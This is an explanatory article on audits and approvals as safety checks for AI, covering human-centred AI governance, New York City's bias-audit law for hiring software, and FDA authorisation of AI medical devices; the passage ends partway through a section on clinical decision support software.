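# Audits and approvals as safety measures for AI systems

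## What AI audits and approvals are, and what human-centred AI asks of them

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against criteria fixed beforehand, and it ends in a report. An approval is permission from an authority, and under an approval regime nobody may sell, release or use a system without it. An auditor who finds a serious fault can report it, but the response depends on whoever reads the report, whereas an approving authority can keep the system off the market.

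Human-centred AI is an approach to designing and judging AI by how well it serves people and leaves them in control. Under this approach, anyone who audits or approves an AI system has to examine the people who use it and the firm that runs it, as well as the software.

Policymakers have many such schemes to consider. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, says current American proposals include independent audits of particular uses, private bodies that certify models, a government body that approves systems before release, and outside assessors who work inside AI companies. It also warns that a badly designed scheme could protect AI companies more than people. The article calls all these proposals "third-party AI assessment", but the differences between them determine how useful a check is.

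### The vocabulary of checking

Most of the vocabulary of audits and approvals is older than AI and comes from product safety and trade. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a glossary from the two main international standards bodies, defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". This definition is very broad and even includes US government inspectors checking whether meat and poultry meet labelling and packaging rules.

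An evaluation is a narrower exercise that tests what a model can do or how it behaves, much as a laboratory tests a toy. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that American rules call for independent laboratories to test children's products. Somebody else still has to decide whether the test result is good enough.

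An auditor gathers records, documents and measurements, not only test results, and judges how far they meet the requirements, much as an accounting firm does with a listed company's books. Under the ISO/IEC definition, the requirements must exist before the audit starts.

Certification is a statement by an independent body that something meets its requirements, like the Energy Star label on an efficient refrigerator. A statement issued by the maker is properly called a declaration. Carnahan and Phelps think declarations suit cases where a faulty product would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls work well.

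A building permit is an everyday example of an approval. A certificate can also serve as an approval if the law requires it. In the United States, for example, a radio transmitter needs a certificate from a private body that the communications regulator has recognised.

### Who checks, and when

The ISO/IEC standard classifies checkers by their relation to the object they check. A first party makes or provides the object. A second party has a user's interest in it, like a hospital that tries out a diagnostic program before buying. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. An outside consultant who audits a company on its behalf and under its control still counts as a first party. Surprisingly, the standard lists consumer-protection regulators as examples of second parties, because they represent users.

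Third parties that are independent in this sense still have a financial interest in the assessment itself, as slides from NIST note. An assessor hired by the organisation it assesses has an obvious reason to want to be hired again.

Timing matters as much as independence. A check before release can stop a bad product from reaching anyone, but it covers the product only as it was at that time. The communications regulator therefore makes its certification bodies take samples of radio devices from suppliers or shops and report on them every year. Software needs repeated checks more than radios do, because both the program and the world around it keep changing. Ben Shneiderman (2021), a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, gives the example of Google Flu Trends, which from 2008 predicted flu outbreaks from people's searches for things like tissues. It worked for a while and might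 well have passed a check at launch, but then people searched differently, Google revised its search algorithms, and the predictions became so inaccurate that the company closed the site.

### The model, the product and the organisation

A checker can examine the model (the trained program that turns inputs into outputs), a product built on it, or the organisation that develops or runs it. Other industries have separate certificates for products and management systems, because a factory with a certified quality system can still make faulty products.

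Quartz's *A pioneering computer scientist wants algorithms to be regulated like cars* describes a program from Stanford researchers that beat dermatologists at spotting skin cancer in photographs. That result is impressive as a check on the model, but the training pictures showed mostly white skin, so a clinic with many darker-skinned patients could buy a product built on this model and miss cancers in those patients. Even if the maker fixes that with better data, the clinic still needs doctors who notice when the program goes wrong and someone who collects the misses and passes them on, and no test of the model will show whether the clinic has these people.

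*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that technical choices about the model or algorithm alone cannot make an AI system safe, so hazard analysis has to include the context of use and the people the system affects.

### Transparency, explainability and interpretability

All of these checks depend on information, and people confuse three terms for it. Transparency is the disclosure of facts about a system, such as its data, tests and limits. Explainability means that a person can get usable reasons for a system's output. Researchers who study the insides of models use "interpretability" to mean an understanding, based on a model's structure or internal activity, of how it computes its outputs.

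"Explainability" and "interpretability" are not used consistently. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, ties transparency to "what happened", explainability to "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability to "why", meaning what the output means to the user. Explainability therefore covers the system's inner workings, which is nearly the reverse of how researchers usually use the terms. When "interpretable" appears in a contract or a law, it helps to check which sense the drafters meant.

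The differences are easier to see in a case. Take a bank that scores mortgage applications with a model, and keep to the researchers' sense of interpretability:

| | Loan officer (user) | Refused applicant (affected person) | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | What is the score based on, and where is it unreliable? | Did a model score me, and where can I complain? | Which tests did the maker run, and on whose data? |
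| Explainability | Why is this applicant's score low, and should I overrule it? | What counted against me, and could I change it? | Do the stated reasons match what really moves the score? |
| Interpretability | Will the model's method hold up for an unusual applicant? | Did the model infer my ethnicity from my address? | Is there a hidden stand-in for ethnicity that the tests missed? |

NIST notes that a transparent AI system may still be inaccurate, insecure or unfair, though outsiders struggle to tell whether an opaque one has these problems.

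### Shneiderman's human-centred AI

*Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) credits Shneiderman and Xu with the first systematic frameworks for human-centred AI. Shneiderman's starts from an objection to how engineers had pictured automation. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank published a ten-level scale, ranging from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. On such a scale, more automation always means less human control.

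Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, treats automation and human control as separate axes and argues that designers can often have a lot of both. A modern camera automates a great deal, and the photographer still gets the picture she wants. He allows for exceptions: an airbag has to fire before anyone could decide anything, and people learning the piano want to play it themselves. Too much of either automation or human control can kill. To limit human control, he favours devices that stop a drunk driver from starting the car. His main example of too much automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software depended on a single sensor. The manual did not describe the software, and the pilots had no training in how to override it.

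Good design needs institutional support, and Shneiderman's account of that support deals directly with audits. His *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI* (2020) lists fifteen recommendations in three layers.

- Within a team of engineers the aim is reliable systems. The means are audit trails, sound software workflows, testing, bias testing and user interfaces that explain themselves.
- Within an organisation the aim is a safety culture: leaders who commit to safety, hiring and training to match, extensive reporting of failures and near misses, internal review boards, and adherence to industry standards.
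- Across an industry the aim is trustworthy certification through independent oversight. He looks to government regulation, external audits by accounting firms, insurers who pay for failures, civil society groups, and professional and research bodies.

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a web page introducing his book *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2022) groups the recommendations under the same three goals. The layers depend on each other more than they appear to in the list. An outside auditor can review a failure only if the engineers built something that recorded it (Shneiderman wants the equivalent of a flight data recorder in every robot). The auditor can learn from near misses only if staff felt free to report them.

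His best-known proposal belongs to the outermost layer. In a 2016 article and a May 2017 lecture in London, he called for a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents. The lecture slides, *Algorithmic Accountability* (Shneiderman, 2017), pair each of the board's tasks with an institution that already does something similar. Planning oversight follows the zoning board, which reviews a building before construction; continuous monitoring follows the Federal Reserve, the US central bank; and retrospective analysis of disasters follows the transport board. In a Science Friday interview, *Can you hold an algorithm accountable*, he said that everyone should be able to read the retrospective reviews.

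Only planning oversight could amount to an approval, because monitoring and retrospective analysis begin once a system is in use. The force of those two depends on how independent the board is and whether it can subpoena evidence and enforce its recommendations. The slides mention these questions but leave them open. The transport board cannot enforce its recommendations, but industries follow them, largely because they respect its investigations.

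*Independent Oversight*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, adopts the same three activities. Shneiderman has been more consistent about these activities than about who should carry them out, and he has become less attached to a new board. In 2021 he called the board an "appealing notion" but thought it more realistic for existing agencies to get better at investigating serious failures in their own industries. *Do We Need a National Algorithms Safety Board?* (Shneiderman, 2023), an opinion piece, raises the board, existing agencies, accounting firms and insurers as open possibilities.

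### From a principle to a test

By 2021 there were more than 400 reports on responsible AI. Shneiderman accepted their principles, such as "AI systems must be transparent and explainable", but argued that engineers also need specific guidelines, examples and assessment criteria to know when they have done a good job. Auditors need these too.

Two official lists of principles show the gap. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group that advised the Commission, lists seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability, which includes auditability. NIST's framework, now under revision, also lists seven: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability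 and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, with harmful bias managed.

The lists overlap heavily. The clearest differences are that the European list has separate requirements for human oversight and for the good of society and the environment, while NIST treats human intervention mainly as a means to safety and reliability. Neither list defines what counts as passing. NIST leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement, and warns that the characteristics can conflict, as when a more accurate model is harder to interpret. In 2020 the European expert group published a follow-up checklist, but it is a first-party check that developers and deployers fill in themselves.

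Carnahan and Phelps illustrate the missing step with a water pipe. Everyone agrees that a pipe should not burst. A performance standard turns this goal into a pressure the pipe must withstand and a method for testing a sample, and leaves the choice of material to the manufacturer.

Human oversight can be converted into a test in the same way. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines it as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors an automated system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. In a hospital where a program suggests diagnoses and doctors make the final decision, an auditor could take 200 past cases with known diagnoses, replace the program's suggestion with a wrong one in 40 of them, and have the doctors work through the set under their usual time pressure. The hospital would pass if the doctors rejected at least 36 of the 40 wrong suggestions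 and no more than 8 of the 160 right ones. Without the second limit, a doctor who rejected everything would pass. These numbers are invented, and to choose real ones the hospital would have to decide how much harm from missed errors is tolerable, which it can't determine by measurement.

A hospital whose paperwork is in order could easily fail a test like this. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports an experiment suggesting that physicians may find malfunctions hard to detect. Requiring the physicians to make an independent assessment did not improve their oversight. The experiment did not cover specially trained staff or every kind of diagnostic program, but it shows that a rule requiring a doctor to review each case is poor evidence that the review works.

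The test can also leave out an important hazard. Carnahan and Phelps describe a safety standard for coffee pots that covers the electrical cord but not the heating element. An auditor who plants only crude errors among the 40 makes the same mistake, and the hospital will pass without being tested on subtle ones.

### The questions to put to any scheme

Schemes called "audits" can differ in almost every important respect, so it helps to ask the same questions about each. Who does the checking, and do they answer to the maker? Do they examine the model, the product or the organisation? Do they do it before release, during use or both? How much access do they get, from published documents alone to the model's internals? Their access limits what they can find, which is one reason why *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) attaches assurance levels to audits, grading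 how much confidence the conclusions deserve. Who pays, and can they switch to another checker after a bad report? Does a failure lead to a refusal, a withdrawal from the market, a fine, a published finding or nothing?

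## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

In New York City, an employer may not use certain kinds of hiring software unless an independent auditor has checked it for race and sex bias within the past year. The City Council passed this rule, Local Law 144, in November 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls it the world's first law to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithmic products.

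The law resembles an approval regime in that it bans the use of unaudited tools, but no authority has to give permission. An audit satisfies the law even if its results are terrible.

### Which tools, and which auditors

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation, and that is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. The law covers early screening, so it applies to a program that ranks résumés for a first cut even if people make the final choice. It exempts spreadsheets, calculators and junk email filters.

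A great deal depends on the word "substantially". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and its implementing rule, the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), gives the word a narrow meaning. The employer has to rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. An employer that gives a software score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight is therefore outside the law, even if the score sinks thousands of applications. (The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, lists hiring as a high-risk use.)

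An independent auditor is someone who can judge impartially, had no part in using, developing or distributing the tool, and has no job with, or significant financial interest in, the employer or vendor. The department does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. The employer or vendor can choose and pay the auditor, which also matters for the newer audit laws in Illinois and California.

Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. The auditor can do the minimum calculations without examining the model, using only a record of who applied, their sex and race, and what the tool did with them. This record normally has to come from real use of the tool, though several employers can pool their data, and an auditor can use test data if there is too little historical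 data.

### The impact ratio

For a tool that selects people, the auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. Then:

*impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group*

Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
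| Men | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 150 | 30 | 20% | 0.67 |

For a tool that scores people, the rule uses a scoring rate, the share of the group that scores above the median of the whole sample:

*impact ratio = the group's scoring rate ÷ the scoring rate of the highest-scoring group*

The auditor calculates these ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, such as Black women. The city's example tables contain 23 ratios for a single tool.

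Few employers interview half of their applicants, so an impact ratio calculated at the median score can miss disparities in who gets an interview. If a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top ten, and nine of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.11.

Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, so the 0.67 in the table would be a warning sign. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". Small groups are one reason for caution. In one of the city's tables, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would raise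 it to 0.90.

Local Law 144 does not adopt the four-fifths rule or any other pass mark. The second example in the implementing rule is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", with a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. The department uses the example to show how to calculate the ratios and does not comment on the result. Its guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law requires no specific action in response to audit results, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

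### Publication, notice and penalties

Before using the tool, the employer has to post a summary of the latest audit in the employment section of its website. The summary gives the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, and the rates and ratios. It has to stay up for six months after the employer last uses the tool.

Employers must tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that they will use such a tool and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. A general notice on the employer's website is enough. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, if there is one, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

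The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, though they note that the law is unclear on whether to count violations by tool, by applicant or by job posting.

### What the audit does not check

Software that picked applicants at random would do very well in this audit, because every large group's ratio would be close to 1.00, and the audit wouldn't reveal that the software was useless. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that there is one question to ask about any screening device under the 1964 Civil Rights Act: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" New York doesn't require auditors to address that question.

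The auditor doesn't have to test whether anyone can explain a rejection. The notice to applicants names the characteristics the tool assesses, and applicants can ask what kind of data it uses. But the law gives a rejected applicant no right to learn what counted against her.

The required calculations cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit can be complete without covering age or disability. The auditor may also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary gives a reason and the group's basic figures. In practice, the ratios for Native American and Pacific Islander applicants are often left out.

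Missing data on applicants' race or sex is a bigger gap. The auditor counts applicants who don't state these details but excludes them from the ratios, and the department does not allow anyone to infer the missing details. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 83% of them, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and in several, applicants with missing details far outnumbered the rest.

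To see how much this could matter, they assumed that all the missing applicants belonged to one group and calculated the lowest and highest selection rates that the group could have had:

*selected ÷ (applicants + missing) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + missing) ÷ (applicants + missing)*

Suppose that, in addition to the 150 women in the earlier example, 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 30 out of 200, or 15%, and their ratio against the men's 30% would be 0.50. If the tool selected all 50, the rate would be 40% and the ratio 1.33. An auditor who reports 0.67 can't rule out either ratio. In the real audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing demographic data, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if those applicants all belonged to one group. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption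 is extreme, but when they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure was still 28%.

About 16% of the audit reports used test data instead of data from real applicants. The department has set no requirements for test data, and in some cases the scores came from a random number generator, so those audits mostly measured chance.

### How many employers published anything

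In the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students to act as job seekers. The students looked for audits and notices from 391 employers, mostly firms that had hired Cornell graduates. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the students' findings.

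| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

An employer with no audit on its website may not use such software, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its software, or may be ignoring the law. An outsider can't tell which, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance", so the study can't show that 95% of employers broke the law. Of the 26 employers that answered follow-up emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants.

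Gerchick and colleagues later found 25 audit reports for 2023, but could find a 2024 successor for only 13. This comparison avoids part of this problem because an employer that published an audit in 2023 had probably accepted that the law applied to it. Some employers may have stopped using the tool, but that seems unlikely to explain all the missing reports.

### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

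In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller found the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department relied mainly on complaints, so the Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process. They called 311, the city's general hotline, about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt, who write for DCI Consulting, a company that sells these bias audits. A low number of complaints is therefore very weak evidence that employers comply.

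The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the public posting. Nobody has established how many of these were real violations, because the department declined to investigate them all fully. The choice of companies is at least as worrying as the gap between the two counts, because all 32 came from researchers' lists of companies that had published audits, so the review could not have caught an employer that published nothing.

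The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It refused to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint, or to study why so few people complain. Wright and colleagues say the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely tries it.

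The department has since become more aggressive. Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over as commissioner in early 2026, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The law firm counts algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In a speech at the end of September 2026, Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. These changes make it more plausible that the department will keep its promises on hiring audits, but they aren't evidence that more employers now publish audits.

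### Employers decide whether the law applies to them

The law's main weakness is that employers judge for themselves whether it covers them, and more enforcement would not remove it. Two employers can run identical software and have different duties because one of them gives the score slightly more weight than anything else. Applicants can't see those weights, and the law provides no way to challenge the employer's judgement. The law also gives employers an incentive to claim human oversight, because an employer that says its recruiters weigh the score equally with other evidence needs no audit, and nobody has to check whether they do.

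Defenders of the law can point out that, even without a pass mark, published ratios give applicants and their lawyers evidence they lacked before. The EEOC would normally need a complaint before it saw such figures, and Local Law 144 doesn't limit any right a candidate has to sue. A ratio of 0.67 doesn't prove discrimination, but it gives a lawyer who finds it on an employer's website a reason to ask for more information.

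A discrimination case can cost an employer far more than the maximum fine for not posting an audit, so an employer with bad results may well decide that not posting the audit is safer. Wright and colleagues cite interviews from a companion study in which several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. They also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories. In the audits that remained public in their sample, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors in the interviews said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of that mark.

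Gerchick and colleagues found worse results in their larger sample, where 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results are compatible, since an audit with about 20 ratios needs only one low ratio to count. So lawyers do have some evidence to use. But because audits can pool data from several employers, the one on an employer's website may be based mostly on other employers' applicants, and readers often can't tell how much of the data is the employer's own. Federal help has also become less likely. Burrows writes that the Trump administration is attacking the legal protection against practices that disadvantage a group without a job-related reason.

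This evidence supports the criticism more than the reply. The ratios are useful when employers publish them, but the employers with the worst ratios have the most reason not to. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place. That would make audits easier to find and harder to withdraw quietly, but an employer could still decide that it had nothing to submit. To prevent that, the city would also have to make employers declare which hiring tools they use and why they consider any of them exempt.

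## How the US Food and Drug Administration authorises medical AI

In the United States, a company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell most software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment. This is a full approval regime, unlike New York's hiring law. People who want governments to license the most powerful AI models often call their idea an "FDA for AI".

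FDA staff mostly review documents. The maker runs the tests, writes up the results and pays a fee, and the staff judge whether the evidence supports the uses the maker wants to advertise. For some lower-risk devices the maker can choose an outside reviewer that the FDA has accredited, but the FDA still makes the final decision. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found that 437 of 903 AI-enabled devices were eligible for outside review.

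### Three routes to market

Most AI devices take the route called 510(k) clearance, after a section of the law. It is for a device that resembles one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. The maker chooses the predicate and submits a comparison of the two devices, a description of the new one, its labelling and the results of performance tests. FDA staff then work through four questions:

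1. Do the two devices have the same intended use? If not, they are not equivalent.
2. Do they have the same technological characteristics?
3. If the technology differs, do the differences raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness? If so, the devices are not equivalent.
4. If not, do the data show that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate?

If the FDA finds a device "substantially equivalent" to an earlier device, called a predicate, the maker may sell it. The two devices don't have to work the same way. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) cites research that traced many AI devices back to predicates with no AI in them. Equivalence also doesn't show that a device helps patients, because the predicate may have reached the market through the same kind of comparison.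 Windecker and colleagues point out that FDA rules even allow a maker to use a predicate that its manufacturer has voluntarily recalled.

De Novo classification is for a new kind of device that has low to moderate risk and no predicate. The maker has to show that the device is safe and effective for its intended use without relying on a comparison with an existing device. The FDA then sets "special controls", which are conditions that this device and all later ones of its kind must meet. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) lists an order on software that analyses pictures from a swallowed camera, with special controls for risks such as algorithm failure and false positives. The FDA first applied that classification in December 2023 and took almost three years to write it into the regulations.

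Each De Novo device can serve as a predicate for later 510(k) submissions. In 2018 the FDA authorised ContaCT, a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans and alerts a specialist, through De Novo, and it has since cleared competing stroke programs through 510(k). Alshahrani found that 22 of the 40 De Novo grants for AI devices opened categories in which the FDA later cleared 181 more devices.

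Premarket approval is for high-risk devices. The maker must submit scientific evidence, normally including clinical studies, that the device itself is safe and effective. Only this route ends in an "approval", though journalists and researchers often call every authorised device "FDA-approved".

| Route | Which devices | What the maker has to show | AI authorisations to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
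| 510(k) clearance | Those with a predicate | Substantial equivalence | 1,553 (96.2%) |
| De Novo classification | New kinds with low to moderate risk | Safety and effectiveness, under special controls | 40 (2.5%) |
| Premarket approval | High-risk devices | Safety and effectiveness, from its own evidence | 21 (1.3%) |

Alshahrani analysed the FDA's public list of AI-enabled medical devices, which had 1,614 entries after its September 2026 update. New versions of a product get separate entries, so he estimates that the list covers about 1,195 different devices. He found that the FDA authorised 18 in 2016 and 335 in 2025. About three quarters of all entries are in radiology, and a quarter are for scanners and other imaging machines with built-in AI, which doctors may not think of as AI.

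### Approving changes in advance

A maker normally needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This rule suits a hip implant better than a model that its maker could improve every few months with new data. The FDA therefore lets makers include a predetermined change control plan in the original submission. If the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the maker can later make the changes it describes without a new submission. According to the AI vendor IntuitionLabs, the plan consists of the planned modifications, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact.

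A 2019 FDA discussion paper, which first proposed this approach, gives the example of an intensive care program that reads patients' heart, blood pressure and oxygen signals and sounds an alarm when a patient is becoming unstable. The maker plans to retrain the program to give fewer false alarms without missing more unstable patients. If the retrained version passes the agreed tests, the maker can release it. But if the maker wants to claim that the program predicts instability 15 minutes ahead, it has to go back to the FDA, because the plan doesn't cover that claim.

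Under such a plan, the FDA reviews the procedure once, and the maker then checks each new version itself. This is a first-party check under rules that a third party has accepted, and its quality depends on details like the test data. A maker that reuses the same 500 cases for every update will gradually tune its model to those cases, and the scores will rise even if the device gets no better for new patients.

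### What a test result covers

Suppose a maker tests a device on 100 patients who have a disease, and the device finds 90 of them. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased cases it finds, is 90% in this test. But another 100 patients would probably give a slightly different result, so a careful report adds a 95% interval, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. One common method, the Wilson interval, is:

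*(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)*

Here *p* is the observed sensitivity (0.9), *n* is the number of diseased cases (100) and *z* is 1.96. The interval runs from about 83% to 94%, which corresponds to between about 170 and 60 missed cases per 1,000 diseased patients.

| Diseased cases tested | Cases found | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
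| 100 | 90 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 88% to 92% |

Only patients with the disease count towards *n*, so if 5% of patients have it, a maker has to enrol about 2,000 people to get 100 cases. Getting enough cases in a subgroup is harder. If only 20 of the 100 are over 80, the first row of the table applies to them, and a device that misses the disease in three in ten of them could still appear to miss it in only one in ten.

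A bigger test narrows the interval, but the calculation still assumes that future patients resemble the tested ones. Another hospital may have older scanners, younger patients or milder cases, and even the original hospital changes over time. Windecker and colleagues distinguish shifts in the population from shifts in the equipment, and either could push the true sensitivity outside the interval.

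The sepsis model from the software company Epic is a well-known example of medical AI that performed disappointingly in use, although hospitals had adopted it without FDA authorisation. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, cite an evaluation in which the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

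### How makers tested the devices on the list

Windecker and colleagues read the FDA's public records for all 903 devices on its list of authorised AI devices at the end of August 2024 to see how much testing the devices had undergone. A retrospective study tests the device on past cases, while a prospective study enrols patients and collects new data. In a randomised study, researchers randomly assign which patients get the device.

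| What the public record reports | Devices |
|---|---|
| Randomised clinical study | 12 |
| Prospective study, not randomised | 41 |
| Retrospective study | 193 |
| Clinical study of unstated design | 259 |
| No clinical study | 218 |
| Nothing either way | 180 |

So only 53 devices, about 6%, had a clearly prospective study. The true number is probably higher, because some of the 259 studies of unstated design may also have been prospective. Among the 505 devices with a clinical study, 29% had information on results by sex and 23% by age. Only 36% had a published sensitivity, so for most devices an outsider can't do the calculation above.

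Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for registered clinical trials of 1,357 devices, a later and larger sample covering authorisations up to December 2025. They found trials for 34 devices. Nine of those trials had fewer than 100 participants, and only three reported results by race or ethnicity. Just three trials had a main measure that matters directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to function.

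The number in the paper's title doesn't show that the other 1,354 devices are untested. The researchers found the trials through links in the FDA's public summaries, so they would have missed any trial without a link. Patient survival is also a strange test for a program that measures the volume of a heart chamber, because the obvious thing to check first is its accuracy. The researchers call all 34 trials prospective, although their own table lists four as retrospective.

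Both studies may also understate the evidence behind the FDA's decisions, because they rely on public summaries. The FDA warns on *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the web page with the list, that these summaries leave out most of the information that may be in an application. FDA reviewers may therefore have seen good evidence that isn't public, but a hospital can't use that evidence to choose between two devices.

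### Recalls

In a recall, the maker may take a device off the market or correct a fault, for instance with a software update. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices, or 6.3% of the sample. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate earlier research reported for all 510(k) devices.

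Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, clearance date and medical specialty. Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could require prospective testing, or issue clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data.

A newer study suggests a weaker link between a lack of clinical studies and recalls. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues, of which makers had recalled 43. The raw recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical study and 7.8% for those without one. But makers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, against 2.1% of software-only devices, and physical equipment has more ways to fail. After adjusting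 for this and other differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device had a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if it had a clinical study and a 4.9% chance if it had none. The uncertainty intervals around these estimates overlap almost completely.

Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, which may explain part of the larger effect they found. Better testing plausibly prevents recalls, but these data don't establish that it does. Recalls are also a poor measure of safety, since a device that misses tumours without anyone noticing may never be recalled. The better argument for clinical testing is that nobody knows how often a device is wrong without it.

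In Ren and colleagues' model, problems with how people used the device were among the strongest predictors of recall, though the estimate again had a wide interval. This fits the human-centred view that anyone checking a device has to look at the clinic as well as the software.

### Software that clinicians can check for themselves

Some medical software needs no FDA authorisation at all, and the reason has to do with explanation. In 2016 Congress excluded certain "clinical decision support" software from the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on this exclusion. To qualify, software has to meet four criteria:

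- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to health professionals, not to patients.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

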